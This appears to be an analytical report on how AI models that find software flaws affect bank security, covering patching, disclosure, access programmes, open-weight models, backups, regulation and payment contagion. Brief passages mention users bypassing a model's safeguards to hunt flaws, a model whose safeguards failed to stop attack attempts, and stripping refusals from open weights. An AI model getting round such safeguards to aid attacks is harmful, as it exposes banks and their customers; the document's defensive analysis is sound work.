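*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more overlap in records of over 2,600 flaws. Different people had independently reported the same flaw in 12.7 per cent of cases, and the rate ranged from 10.8 per cent for Chrome to 21.9 per cent for Android phone software. More than 60 per cent of the repeat discoveries in those two products came within a month of the first disclosure. The true overlap may be higher, because once developers repair a flaw, nobody can find it again in the current version.

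AI models seem to overlap much more in the bugs they find. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that rival models had missed one in six of Mythos's confirmed bugs, which implies that those models could find the other five. This is only one firm's experience, but such overlap is plausible because the leading models are trained on much of the same public code.

The protection from repairs depends on how much they overlap with the flaws attackers find. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and defenders find and repair 600. An attacker who finds 50 at random can still expect 20 of them to be unrepaired. Defenders would have to repair 980 flaws to reduce that number to one.

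If the attacker uses a similar model, so that 45 of the 50 flaws are among the 600 that the defenders found, only five are still open. But this assumes that the defenders have repaired everything they found, and open-source maintainers had patched only about 12 per cent of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by November. The table shows how many open flaws the attacker would have in each case.

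| | Attacker finds 50 flaws at random | Attacker finds mostly the same flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders repair all 600 flaws they find | 20 | 5 |
| Defenders repair 12 per cent of the 600 | 46 | 45 |

Overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find cuts the attacker's supply by three quarters if defenders repair everything they find, but makes almost no difference if they repair 12 per cent. The result therefore depends mainly on the assumed repair rate, and a repair counts only once the customer has installed it. High overlap also makes each unrepaired flaw in a defender's backlog more dangerous, because a model that found it for the defender can probably find it for an attacker too.

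Overlap also affects whether disclosing flaws is wise at all. Rescorla reasoned that announcing a flaw leads to attacks on people who have not yet installed the patch, while a flaw that nobody else finds does no harm. On this reasoning, disclosure reduces expected harm only if p × (S + A) is greater than A, where p is the chance that criminals would find the flaw anyway, A is the harm from attacks after the announcement, and S is the extra harm from secret attacks before it.

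If A is 100 and S is 50, p, the chance of rediscovery, has to exceed two thirds for disclosure to be better than silence. Outsiders disclosed only 40 per cent of the RAND flaws over 14 years, so by that measure silence would often have been better. If criminals can run a model that finds five in six of the same flaws, disclosure is better. But AI also helps attackers exploit newly patched flaws, which increases A and therefore raises the threshold for disclosure. Installing patches faster would lower that threshold again.

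### Why more searching can make things worse first

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) concludes that when attackers and defenders both invest more in finding software flaws, the extra investment favours attackers if both sides were investing little and defenders if both were already investing a lot. At first, attackers mostly gain by finding gaps that defenders have missed, but eventually defenders cover so much of the software that few gaps remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall. Attackers can walk around a wall that covers half the border, so doubling its length to cover the whole border makes it much more than twice as effective.

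Suppose attackers and defenders each independently find the same share of 1,000 flaws, and the defenders repair all the flaws they find. If the share is 10 per cent, the attackers find 100 flaws, of which 90 are still open. They have 250 open flaws at 50 per cent, 90 at 90 per cent and about ten at 99 per cent. A new AI model that raised both shares from 10 to 50 per cent would nearly triple the number of flaws attackers could use, while one that raised both from 50 to 99 per cent would cut it by 96 per cent.

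Nobody knows where real software lies on this curve. Firefox is probably further along than a specialised hospital program from a small supplier, so the release of the same AI model could make one safer and the other less safe.

Defenders also have to keep investing in security to gain the long-run advantage. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which examines organisations that lag behind in security, points out that an attacker who invests something gains an advantage over a company that invests nothing. A hospital that can't afford more security staff may never gain the long-run advantage of defence.

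### Giving defenders a head start

AI companies and governments have tried to get defenders through the dangerous transition period before attackers have equally good tools. Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing by choosing who could use Mythos Preview. Crisanto and colleagues report that the organisations with access came to include the New York Stock Exchange and Swift, the network through which banks send each other payment messages.

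OpenAI relied more on checking identities. It released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards, and its Trusted Access for Cyber programme lets verified security workers use the model with fewer restrictions. In May, OpenAI added GPT-5.5-Cyber for selected organisations that protect critical infrastructure. The company says this version is meant to be more willing to help with legitimate security work, but is not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

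A broad programme reaches more defenders but gives criminals more chances to get in with a false identity or a stolen account. A short list is easier to police but delays everyone who isn't on it. Anthropic moved towards a mixed approach on 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and gave selected defenders Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted.

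Three days later, the US government issued an export control directive against both models because it was concerned that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find software flaws. According to Crisanto and colleagues, Anthropic cut off foreign users, but the ESRB wrote that the company had suspended access for all customers. The ESRB's version fits better with the US Commerce Secretary's later decision to allow about 100 vetted American organisations, including banks, to use Mythos 5. The government lifted the control on 1 July, after Anthropic had added a safeguard against the bypass.

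The 19-day interruption probably did little lasting damage to defence, because a typical round of patching takes 30 to 60 days. But it showed banks outside the United States that they could lose a security tool overnight because of a decision in Washington. Criminals using open-weight models faced no such risk, because nobody can withdraw a model they have already downloaded.

A 2026 US executive order set up Gold Eagle, a clearing house that coordinates the discovery, checking and patching of flaws across critical infrastructure. It also gives eligible operators, including banks, more access to government security tools, but does not require AI companies to get a licence before releasing a model. A clearing house could save 50 banks from each investigating the same report, but it will help much less if it passes on reports faster than software makers can act on them.

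### How long does the head start last?

In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases the new estimate mainly on GLM-5.2, a model from June 2026. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched a model that was almost seven months older. A full attempt on a network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with either of the Claude models.

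AISI cautioned that the estimate does not predict whether open models will match the sudden improvement that came with Mythos Preview. Within weeks, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, had partial evidence from testing Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which planned to release the model's parameters publicly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model took over the simulated company network The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Moonshot released Kimi K3 little more than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete that attack.

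Despite its one success in ten attempts, Kimi K3 is still well behind the strongest American models. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, while they reached 28.5. In a separate test on 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser, the strongest models ran code of their choice in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found that closed models kept a clear lead on the hardest tests, which require recovering from setbacks over a long operation. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

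Companies that publish a model's parameters could leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data. Removing the model's refusals wouldn't restore the missing knowledge, although a determined group could train the model on that material. The model would also keep its general programming skill, which helps with attacks, and a company can't remove that skill without ruining the product.

By early November, almost seven months after Project Glasswing began, most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers were still unpatched. Seven months is the upper end of AISI's estimate of how long open models take to catch up. If they match Mythos Preview on this schedule, many of the flaws Mythos Preview found will still be unpatched when criminals can look for them with a similar tool.

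### Who is left out?

Early access went mainly to large organisations in rich countries. Crisanto and colleagues name 14 of the countries that gained access when Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June. All but India are high-income, and none is in Africa or Latin America. The ESRB notes that some EU member states also lacked access.

Small banks also face costs that don't shrink with their size. The ESRB's examples are security licences, specialist staff and dealings with regulators. If a basic security team costs €1 million a year, it takes 0.2 per cent of a bank's annual income of €500 million, but 10 per cent if the bank's income is €10 million. The ESRB suggests extending existing industry partnerships so that institutions can share the work of using AI for defence.

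Institutions without access still benefit when others repair shared software. A rural hospital outside Project Glasswing is safer if the project finds a flaw in Linux, Linux's maintainers fix it, and the hospital installs the update. But the hospital's specialised software gets no such benefit unless its supplier or someone else has searched it for flaws too.

Giving the hospital its own access might achieve less than it seems. Three IT workers with a powerful model could end up with a list of 500 flaws in programs that only the suppliers can fix. They would probably gain more from help installing updates and from legal pressure on the suppliers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies some of that pressure. According to CERT-EU, the reporting duties for makers of digital products took effect in September 2026, and makers must meet all the security requirements by December 2027.

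### Can proofs end the race?

A machine-checked proof can rule out a whole type of flaw in a program, so even an attacker with a better AI model would find none. Someone first states exactly what must be true of the program, such as that it never writes outside the memory set aside for it. A person or an AI then writes a proof that this holds for every permitted input, and a separate program checks each step.

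The appointment program in the earlier example has room for 100 characters in a patient's name. A tester can try a million names and still miss the one that causes trouble, but a proof covers every possible name. If a later change leaves out the length check, the proof will fail, and the developers can find the mistake before release.

Such proofs have long been too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years of expert work. AI could lower the cost by writing the proofs. Its mistakes would matter less than in most work because the checking program rejects any faulty step.

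Such proofs cover less than the phrase "proved secure" suggests. For example, a proof that covers only inputs below a certain size does not rule out flaws with larger ones. A bank's own program could also use a proved library incorrectly.

A proof also covers only the property that someone chose to state. A program proven to handle memory correctly could still show one patient's records to another. To rule that out, developers would have to define who may see which record, and if that definition were wrong, the program could satisfy it and still expose records. A proof about code also can't stop an employee from giving away a password.

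Even with these limits, making proofs easier to produce could shift the balance for longer than faster searching would, because it would leave fewer flaws for either side to find. Proofs would be most valuable for components that thousands of institutions share and that outsiders can reach over the internet. Old programs will be harder to prove correct, since their developers may have left no clear account of what the code is supposed to do. As with any other repair, a bank or hospital is safer only after its suppliers have adopted the proved version and its own staff have installed it.

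## What safeguards do banks rely on?

Banks rely on several layers of safeguards because some of their software will always contain unrepaired flaws. Logins, network barriers and alarms slow an intruder down, payment checks make theft harder, and separate copies of the records let a bank rebuild after an attack. AI that finds software flaws mainly threatens the logins, barriers and alarms, which are also software. The AI can't reach a copy that is disconnected from every network, but restoring a whole bank from such copies is slow and hard to rehearse.

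### Stopping an intruder

The login is usually the first safeguard an attacker faces. Banks ask for a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a separate device. They also give each employee and program access only to what their work requires, so an intruder who takes over a cashier's account should be able to look up customers but not change the payment software. These measures help much less if a flaw lets the intruder skip the login or gain an administrator's powers.

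The next barrier is segmentation. If a bank separates staff email from its payment system, even an attacker who exploits a zero-day in the email program has no direct route to payments. But the equipment that separates the two runs software that can also have flaws, and the bank has to leave some connections open to do business.

Banks monitor their networks to catch intruders before they spread, but the time to do so is shrinking. Crisanto and colleagues cite CrowdStrike's finding that criminals took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to move from the first machine they entered to another, down from about 48 minutes the year before. Bank staff who take an hour to examine an alarm would often be too late to stop that move.

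For this reason, British authorities suggest that firms consider automated defences that can react as fast as an AI-driven attack. However, these defences can cut off a safe machine after a false alarm. If a bank records a million logins a day and its software wrongly flags one in 10,000, it will raise 100 false alarms daily. Blocking the payment system by mistake would do more harm than blocking a clerk's laptop, because it would stop customers' payments.

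### Stopping a false payment

An intruder who reaches the payment system still has to get money out. Banks cap how much each employee can send, and for large payments they require one person to enter the payment and another to release it. If the cap is €100,000 a day and an intruder controls three employees' accounts, the intruder can steal at most €300,000 that day. These checks fail if the intruder also controls the program that enforces them, unless staff confirm large payments by another route, such as a phone call. They also don't stop an attacker who wants to destroy records rather than steal money.

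Banks also reconcile their records every day, which means comparing them with those of other institutions. When one bank pays another, both record the payment, and so does the central bank or payment network that settles it. An intruder who alters one bank's record creates a mismatch with the other two. Banks find the mismatch only afterwards, but finding it a day later is much better than finding it a month later. Reconciliation works less well for a payment between two customers of the same bank, because no other institution has a record of it.

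### Restoring the records

Banks plan their restorations around two targets. The recovery point is how much recent data the bank may lose, measured in time, and the recovery time is how long the restoration may take. Suppose a bank copies its accounts at 2 a.m. every day, an attack destroys them at 4 p.m. on Tuesday, and service resumes at 10 a.m. on Thursday. The bank has lost 14 hours of data and taken 42 hours to recover. If both targets were 24 hours, it met its recovery point but missed its recovery time.

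A bank that sends each transaction to a second site within seconds would lose almost no data in a fire. But the second site also copies any damage an intruder does. If an intruder began altering balances nine days before anyone noticed, the bank needs a copy from before the first change and has to reconstruct nine days of transactions, however often it made copies.

Banks also keep immutable backups, which nobody can change or delete for a set period. According to *Bolstering resilience* (Aslam, 2025), which summarises an October 2025 paper on recovery by British regulators, large firms were investing in such backups because a severe attack could hit several sites and destroy ordinary backups too. These firms also test whether the restored data are complete and accurate, because if a balance was already false when it was backed up, the backup preserves the error.

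After a serious break-in, the bank may not be able to trust its computers. In a bare-metal recovery, staff start with empty machines in a clean environment and install the operating system, the programs and finally the data, so that they don't reuse anything the intruder may have tampered with. But the rebuilt system will contain the same flaw as the old one unless somebody has repaired it. After an attack through a zero-day, the bank might have clean data and clean machines but still have to wait for a patch, or find a way to block the attack without one.

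Recovery time also depends on the amount of data. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, copying back 500 terabytes would take more than four and a half days, and 20 terabytes about four and a half hours. Some firms therefore plan to restore the most important data first. Many also keep a third site, separate from their normal systems, and test switching over to it, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and PRA joint publication* (2025).

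### A vault for account balances

American financial firms created Sheltered Harbor, a shared scheme for when a bank's own backups have failed as well. The American Bankers Association describes it in *Sheltered Harbor*. Each night, a participating bank copies its critical customer account data, in a format common to all members, into an encrypted vault that nobody can alter. The vault is completely separate from the bank's other systems and backups, and the bank can run it or pay a service provider to do so.

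Each bank also chooses a restoration platform in advance. In an emergency, the platform would take the data from the vault and give customers access to their money while the bank rebuilt its own systems. Because the data is in a common format, the platform can read the accounts without the bank's own software.

The scheme is feasible because it covers only two services, letting customers see their balances and get cash. WWT, a technology company, explains that this limit let the designers ignore the many other programs a bank runs. A customer could withdraw money for food, but the vault would not restore the bank's trading or lending systems. Because banks make the copies nightly, up to a day of recent transactions could also be missing at first.

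Sheltered Harbor is voluntary and open only to American institutions. Independent auditors check members' safeguards before the scheme certifies them. Small institutions can manage the work, and some have reached their first milestone in as little as three months. Each still has to prepare its own plan for using the vault.

### Which safeguards are compulsory?

Under international standards, banks should assume that some attacks will succeed. The Basel Committee (2021), a group of banking supervisors from around the world, issued principles on operational resilience. Its current text, *Operational resilience* (2026), defines this as a bank's ability to keep critical operations running during disruption. A bank should decide how much disruption it could accept in each critical operation and map the people, technology and suppliers that the operation needs. It should also protect the data behind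 these operations, for example with offline backups on media that nobody can alter. Countries put these guidelines into effect through their own rules and supervision.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) imposes similar duties on banks, insurers and investment firms. Its *Article 12 Backup policies and procedures, restoration and recovery procedures and methods* (2022) requires firms to set a recovery point and recovery time for each function, test their backups periodically, and restore data onto systems separate from the original ones. They must then check and reconcile the restored records.

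The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets banks set their own recovery targets, provided they consider how an outage would affect markets. It is stricter with central counterparties, the clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets. Their plans must allow them to complete settlement on the scheduled date and to recover every transaction in progress when the disruption began, which amounts to a recovery point of zero, meaning that no transaction data is lost.

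In Britain, firms set an impact tolerance for each important service, which is the most disruption they judge acceptable. Mondaq's *Cyber resilience in financial services* describes 2026 as the first full year in which firms must meet the regulators' standing requirements on tested tolerances. A tolerance can be set in hours, but Aslam reports that the most advanced firms also consider the value, number and type of payments. This helps them plan for a partial recovery. For instance, a bank that could process only a tenth of its usual payments might start with wages and house purchases.

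Regulators also use controlled attacks to test banks' defences. In Britain's CBEST programme, security specialists imitate the attackers a particular institution is likely to face and try to break into its live systems. TIBER-EU is the European framework for such tests, and DORA requires selected firms to undergo them at least every three years. *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*, an unofficial guide from DORA TLPT, gives a minimum of 12 weeks for the active attack.

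The largest euro-area banks must use outside testers for threat-led penetration tests, as the FMA, Austria's financial regulator, explains in *DORA*. But only a small percentage of financial firms are expected to bear the cost of these tests, according to the law's preamble, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*. DORA TLPT's *Threat-Led Penetration Testing, explained* gives the selected firms' deadline for finishing the first round as 17 January 2028, so some may not have had their first DORA test yet.

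### What the tests have found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* covers 13 tests of banks, insurers, asset managers and market infrastructure. The testers exploited weaknesses in every layer meant to keep intruders away from the records: patching, passwords and access rights, segmentation, monitoring and staff awareness. The Bank counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. The count leaves out failed tactics, so it doesn't give a success rate.

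The testers mostly imitated states, organised criminals and malicious insiders, so an ordinary criminal would probably have had less success. But the ESRB expects that, with AI, attackers who previously lacked the skill for advanced operations will be able to target a chosen institution on a fairly low budget.

The same basic gaps keep appearing. In the Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic*, regulators "again" stressed the basic practices that prevent many common incidents, and the newsletter FIN reported continued gaps in the 2024 findings. This suggests that well-known advice, repeated for years, has not been enough to close the gaps across the sector. The yearly summaries don't follow the same firms over time, so they can't be used to prove that individual banks ignored what they had learned.

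British regulators have also tested what happens after an attack succeeds. In a 2024 exercise, firms that provide or use wholesale services, such as large payments between institutions, modelled attacks on transaction settlement. The scenarios included suspected, confirmed and longer attacks, according to A&O Shearman's *PRA thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025).

Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) reports that customers may be unable to move wholesale payments to another provider because the services are complex and built to order. A data vault in a common format can help someone withdraw cash, but designing one for these payments would be much harder.

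### What supervisors changed in 2026

Financial authorities have mostly responded to AI by asking banks to follow existing rules faster. In a Financial Stability Institute paper, Crisanto and colleagues reviewed responses in 11 jurisdictions, including the EU, and found that authorities were strengthening their current frameworks rather than writing separate rules for AI-driven attacks.

Germany's regulator created a division for targeted IT inspections, which take far less time than a full review. The European Central Bank asked banks to use existing AI tools to look for even minor flaws. Hong Kong's regulator told banks to review their defences on the assumption that attacks will come at machine speed, and it is developing a new test of how well they can recover. A British group of financial firms and authorities expects the time allowed for repairs to fall from weeks to days, and sometimes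 to hours.

There is a good case for this approach because patching, segmentation and backups work against a flaw whether a person or a model found it, and banks can act on existing duties immediately. But Crisanto and colleagues also report that a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that the discovery of flaws was accelerating faster than firms' ability to respond. Telling banks to act more urgently will not give them the staff or modern systems they may lack.

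Supervisors differ more over how worried to be. In a joint statement in May, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury told firms that current models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could do. The ESRB was the most pessimistic, in its July report, while New Zealand's central bank was calmer in November, according to News Wire's *Reserve Bank warns AI is speeding up cyber-attacks on NZ banks* (2026).

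| | Britain, May | European Union, July | New Zealand, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | AI amplifies threats to firms and financial stability | Systemic risk has risen, and no fully effective mitigation framework exists | Banks have less time to fix flaws, but the system remains resilient |
| Main request | Repair flaws faster and in larger numbers | Coordinated action by AI companies, software makers, banks and authorities | Stronger defences and quicker recovery |
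| New duties | None | None | A resilience standard takes effect in 2028 |

The two assessments differ partly because they cover different subjects. New Zealand's central bank was reporting on the current state of the country's financial system, where recent incidents at payment and settlement systems had stayed within expected levels. It also cited a stress test in which the country's four largest banks could keep lending through a severe downturn that included a cyber event. The test is evidence that the banks have enough capital to absorb losses, but capital can't restore lost records. The ESRB was considering what could happen if attacks spread through systems that many institutions share.

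In October, New Zealand's regulators set out what they expect of firms on cyber and AI risks. The expectations build on existing duties, and a central bank official summed them up as "getting the basics right", according to LiveNews.co.nz's *RBNZ and FMA outline supervisory expectations on cyber and AI risks* (2026). Boards must also know where their firms use AI and who is accountable for it. By late November, the Bank of England judged in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that cyber and operational risks had risen significantly, partly because AI agents and open-weight models had improved since July.

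The demand for faster repairs still conflicts with the rules on testing changes, which the ESRB says slow banks down. The British statement calls for firms to repair flaws faster and control the risks of doing so. It does not specify how much extra risk of a failed update a bank may accept to close a flaw a week earlier, so each bank has to judge that for itself.

### What American banks did after testing Mythos

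By May 2026, several of the largest American banks had used Mythos Preview on their own systems and were rushing to fix the flaws it found. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) relied on unnamed people familiar with the work, one of whom said the model was finding several hundred to several thousand flaws of low to moderate severity. In some cases, banks were installing patches within days when they might previously have waited weeks.

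Banks would normally put off fixing many minor flaws, but this was no longer safe because the AI model was good at combining them into a serious one. A bank with 1,000 minor flaws has 499,500 possible pairs. Nearly all of these will be useless to an attacker, but staff can't check them all by hand to find the few that matter. Repairing every flaw may be quicker than working out which combinations are dangerous.

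The extra repairs could force banks to take systems offline more often, though one source said the banks would try to minimize disruption. The findings also put banks under pressure to upgrade old technology that vendors would soon stop supporting. Reuters did not report how many systems the banks had replaced, and large replacements usually take much longer than the five weeks between the model's announcement and the article.

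The large banks shared some of what they learned with smaller ones that had no access to Mythos Preview. Cost was another barrier, since the model was five times as expensive as Anthropic's best generally available model at the time. Prices have since fallen, but a small bank still needs people who can act on the results. Even CrowdStrike, a specialist security company, spent a weekend working out how to use the model before looking for bugs.

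### Old systems, small banks and untested backups

Critics doubt that asking banks to move faster can make up for old technology. Once a supplier stops supporting a program, it normally stops issuing patches, so a flaw that AI finds there could stay unfixed until the bank replaces the program. The British authorities told boards to consider such systems when deciding where to invest.

Until a bank replaces an old system, it can isolate the system and monitor it closely. This reduces the danger, but CBEST testers keep finding gaps in banks' segmentation and monitoring. Replacing the system quickly is also risky because new software brings new flaws, so Spain's central bank asked banks for better quality control when they develop and install new programs.

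Small banks depend on other companies for most of their technology and much of their security expertise. More than 40 per cent of the cyber incidents reported to the FCA in 2025 involved a third party, according to City AM's *FCA tightens cyber reporting rules as UK firms face rising risk*. Under the Basel principles, a bank should check that a supplier is at least as resilient as the bank. But a local bank with 30 employees has little chance of inspecting a global cloud company, and Aslam notes that firms know even less about their suppliers' suppliers.

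Relying on a supplier can make a small bank safer. A company that serves hundreds of banks can afford security staff that none of them could hire alone. Larger firms prepare for a supplier's failure by arranging a second supplier or a manual substitute, but both cost money. In 2024, Britain introduced STAR-FS, a companion to CBEST, to bring realistic attack tests to more firms. A test can reveal a small bank's weaknesses, but the bank may depend on its supplier to fix them.

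The hardest criticism to answer is that banks can't fully test their backups. A bank can restore one database and check the result, but it can't wipe all its live systems to see whether it could rebuild them. Some problems may appear only during a full rebuild. For example, two systems might each need the other to be running before they can start, or hundreds of teams might need the same few specialists on the same day.

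The financial industry replies that no test could settle whether a bank would recover in time. *Principles for Data Recovery From a Severe Cyber Scenario* (2023), from SIFMA, a trade association for American securities firms and banks, divides recovery into predictable and unpredictable parts. A bank can rehearse and time the rebuilding of an empty machine, but it can't know in advance how long it will need to find an intruder and remove every trace. A version of the paper from Protiviti, a consultancy, concludes that nobody can prove a bank would meet one fixed recovery time in every attack.

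That is a sound argument against promising regulators a single recovery time, but a bank should still rehearse the predictable parts of recovery at the largest scale it can manage. If rebuilding one server takes two hours and staff can work on 20 at once, rebuilding 2,000 servers will take at least 200 hours, or more than eight days, not counting the time spent looking for the intruder. A bank that has promised to recover within two days can tell from this calculation alone that its plan won't work.

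Rehearsals inside one bank also leave out other institutions. *Cyber Threats and Data Recovery Challenges for FMIs*, a paper from the London clearing house LCH, warns that some attacks would probably affect many institutions and prevent any of them from recovering alone, and it calls for industry-wide exercises. A bank that has restored its own accounts still can't complete a payment to another bank whose systems are down.

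## What happens if bank records are locked, destroyed or altered?

Most money is an entry in a bank's ledger. If a customer has €2,000 in an account, the bank owes the customer that sum, and its ledger is the main evidence of the debt. Wiping the ledger doesn't cancel the debt, just as burning a contract doesn't end an agreement, but nobody can spend the money until the bank knows whom it owes and how much. The bank would also struggle to collect its loans, because the ledger records those too.

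Attacks on banks' systems have mostly cut customers off from their money for days. Serious harm to a whole economy would probably require false records that nobody notices for a long time, or damage at many banks at once.

### Why altered records are the hardest to repair

Locking records usually does the least harm, because the data still exist and customers mainly lose time. Someone with €60 in cash who spends €20 a day can manage for three days, but a company that can't pay its staff on Friday is in trouble immediately. If ransomware has encrypted the data and nobody has a working key, the bank has to treat the records as destroyed.

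When records are destroyed, staff at least know that data are missing and roughly when they disappeared, so they can restore the latest backup and look elsewhere for anything it lacks.

Altered records are harder to notice than locked or destroyed ones, and each new backup preserves the errors. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) cites figures showing that financial firms took more than half a year on average to identify a breach. If a change to account balances went unnoticed for that long, the last clean backup would be more than six months old. Daily reconciliation with other institutions would probably reveal the change sooner, unless it affected only the bank's own customers.

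False entries also have effects that the bank can't undo by correcting the balance. Suppose an intruder adds €5,000 to a customer's account and the customer, who was expecting an inheritance, spends it on a car. The dealer has done nothing wrong and has already paid a supplier. Restoring the old balance leaves the customer €5,000 overdrawn, and somebody has to bear the loss. Eisenbach and colleagues expect legal uncertainty of this kind to lengthen recovery considerably.

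An attack that alters some records also casts doubt on the correct ones. If an intruder altered 1,000 of a bank's five million accounts, 99.98 per cent of the balances would still be right, but the bank couldn't tell a customer whether their balance was right until staff had checked it. In an early version of their study, Eisenbach and colleagues called reconciling records after such an attack "an unprecedented task", according to ProgramBusiness' *Cyberattack on Banks Could Cause Major Disruption* (2020).

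### Rebuilding fifteen hours of payments

Suppose a bank has a clean copy of its accounts from midnight, and an attack at 15:00 destroys the live records and ruins the copy at the bank's second site. The bank restores the midnight copy and then has to reconstruct fifteen hours of payments.

One customer, Maria, had €2,000 at midnight and made or received five payments before the attack.

| Payment | Change to Maria's balance | Where evidence survives |
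|---|---|---|
| Wages from an employer at another bank | +€1,500 | The employer's bank and the payment system's log |
| Rent to a landlord at another bank | −€300 | The landlord's bank and the payment system's log |
| Groceries, paid by card | −€60 | The card network and the shop's receipt |
| Cash from one of the bank's own machines | −€100 | The machine's internal record |
| Transfer to a brother at the same bank | −€200 | Perhaps only a confirmation on Maria's phone |

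Maria's true balance at 15:00 was €2,840. The bank can recover the first four payments without asking Maria, which gives a balance of €3,040. The transfer to her brother is harder to recover because it never left the bank, so no other institution has a record of it. Adding up all the accounts wouldn't reveal the missing transfer, because Maria has €200 too much and her brother has €200 too little, which leaves the bank's total correct.

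Some information may have no outside copy. If Maria cancelled a standing order, changed her address or reported a stolen card at 11:00, the midnight copy will not show it. A loan approval may exist only in the loan officer's memory. Logs from different systems may also show payments in different orders, which matters if the bank has to decide whether an account was overdrawn when a bill arrived.

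The number of payments makes the work slow. If the bank handled one million payments in those fifteen hours and software matched 98 per cent of them with outside records, staff would have to examine the other 20,000 by hand. At ten minutes per payment, this would take 100 employees more than four working days, during which new payments would keep arriving.

The bank could reopen earlier with the midnight balances and correct them later, but a customer who emptied an account at 10:00 could spend the same money again. A daily limit on withdrawals would keep such losses small. For most customers, a few days with a slightly wrong balance and a low limit would be better than no access.

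### What has happened to real banks

In April 2011, attackers deleted data from many servers at Nonghyup, a large South Korean bank. Customers could not withdraw cash or bank online. The bank restored its main services after about three days, but others took longer. South Korean prosecutors attributed the attack to North Korea.

Iran's state-owned Bank Sepah suffered a similar attack in June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran. A group calling itself Predatory Sparrow said it had destroyed the bank's data. Customers lost access to their accounts and cards, and services came back gradually. Wartime internet restrictions made it hard for outsiders to establish how much data the attackers had destroyed.

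Both banks resumed business, so a bank can survive the destruction of data on its live systems. Neither case shows how a country would cope if several large banks lost their records at the same time.

In the best-known case of false entries, thieves sent fraudulent payment instructions over the Swift network in 2016 and moved more than $100 million out of the Bangladesh central bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The central bank knew what its balance should have been, which made the theft much easier to identify than small changes scattered across customers' accounts would be.

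Small banks can take a week or more to recover fully, even if some services keep working. Hilltop National Bank in Wyoming closed all its branches and took its systems offline in September 2026 after discovering a cybersecurity incident (Topping, 2026, *Hilltop National Bank closes Wyoming branches after cybersecurity incident*). Customers could still use cards and cash machines, up to a combined limit of $1,000 a day. About a week later, seven of the eight offices were open, but the website was still down and the bank had given no date for restoring it (Pape, 2026, *Wyoming bank has been offline a week due to cyber incident*).

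After hackers broke in on 1 December, the French bank BRED also suspended its app, online banking and certain transactions to prevent fraud (Antoniuk, 2026, *Cyberattack on French bank BRED exposes customer data, disrupts transactions*). The hackers had obtained personal details and account numbers of fewer than 3 per cent of its 1.7 million customers, or at most about 51,000 people. Card payments continued throughout, and by 3 December the bank was gradually restoring the suspended services and had found no financial losses.

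At both banks, part of the outage was a precaution. An intruder who only copies data can still cause an outage, because the bank may have to switch off unaffected systems until it knows which ones are safe.

A much larger disruption may have begun in Ghana the same week. On 2 December, CNews' *Хакеры уронили банковскую систему огромной страны* (2026) reported that hackers had disabled the country's largest banks and stopped all electronic banking, leaving people to pay in cash. CNews is a Russian technology outlet, and a claim this sweeping needs confirmation from Ghana's central bank or the affected banks. If the report is right, the attack would show far better than Hilltop or BRED what happens when people can't switch to another bank.

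### How one bank's trouble spreads

A bank that can't send payments leaves other banks short of money. Suppose Bank B starts the day with $5 billion in its account at the central bank. It is due to receive $18 billion from Bank A and send $20 billion to others, so it expects to finish with $3 billion. If an attack stops Bank A from sending anything, Bank B is $15 billion short. It has to borrow, use other assets or delay its own payments, and a delay passes the shortage on to the banks it owes.

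Eisenbach and colleagues simulated this chain with records from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments between American institutions. They assumed that one of the five most active banks could receive payments but not send any for a full day. The attacked bank then acts as a "liquidity black hole", collecting money it would normally pass on to others. The researchers counted another bank as impaired if its end-of-day reserves fell far enough below their usual level.

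On average, an attack on one bank would impair only 6 per cent of institutions, but these are often very large and hold 38 per cent of bank assets, excluding the attacked bank. In the version published in a finance journal, *Cyber risk and the US financial system* (2022), Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee lowered the 38 per cent figure to 31 per cent of the network.

An impaired bank is short only of money that it can use that day. It still owns its loans and other assets, so it is not necessarily bankrupt. In the main simulation, other banks kept paying as normal. When the researchers let them hold back payments to protect themselves, the number of impaired banks barely changed, but the withheld payments approached the value of a day's US economic output.

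If the attack continues, the average shortfall across the system grows from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion by the fifth, about a fifth of the Federal Reserve's balance sheet in the period studied. Recovering in one day instead of five would therefore greatly limit the harm beyond the attacked bank.

In *Cyberattacks and Financial Stability*, Kotidis and Schreft used confidential daily data to examine a real attack that disabled a technology supplier to American banks for several days. Baker and Lee (2026), in *Systemic Cyber Risk*, cite the study as a real-life account of the effects that the simulations predict.

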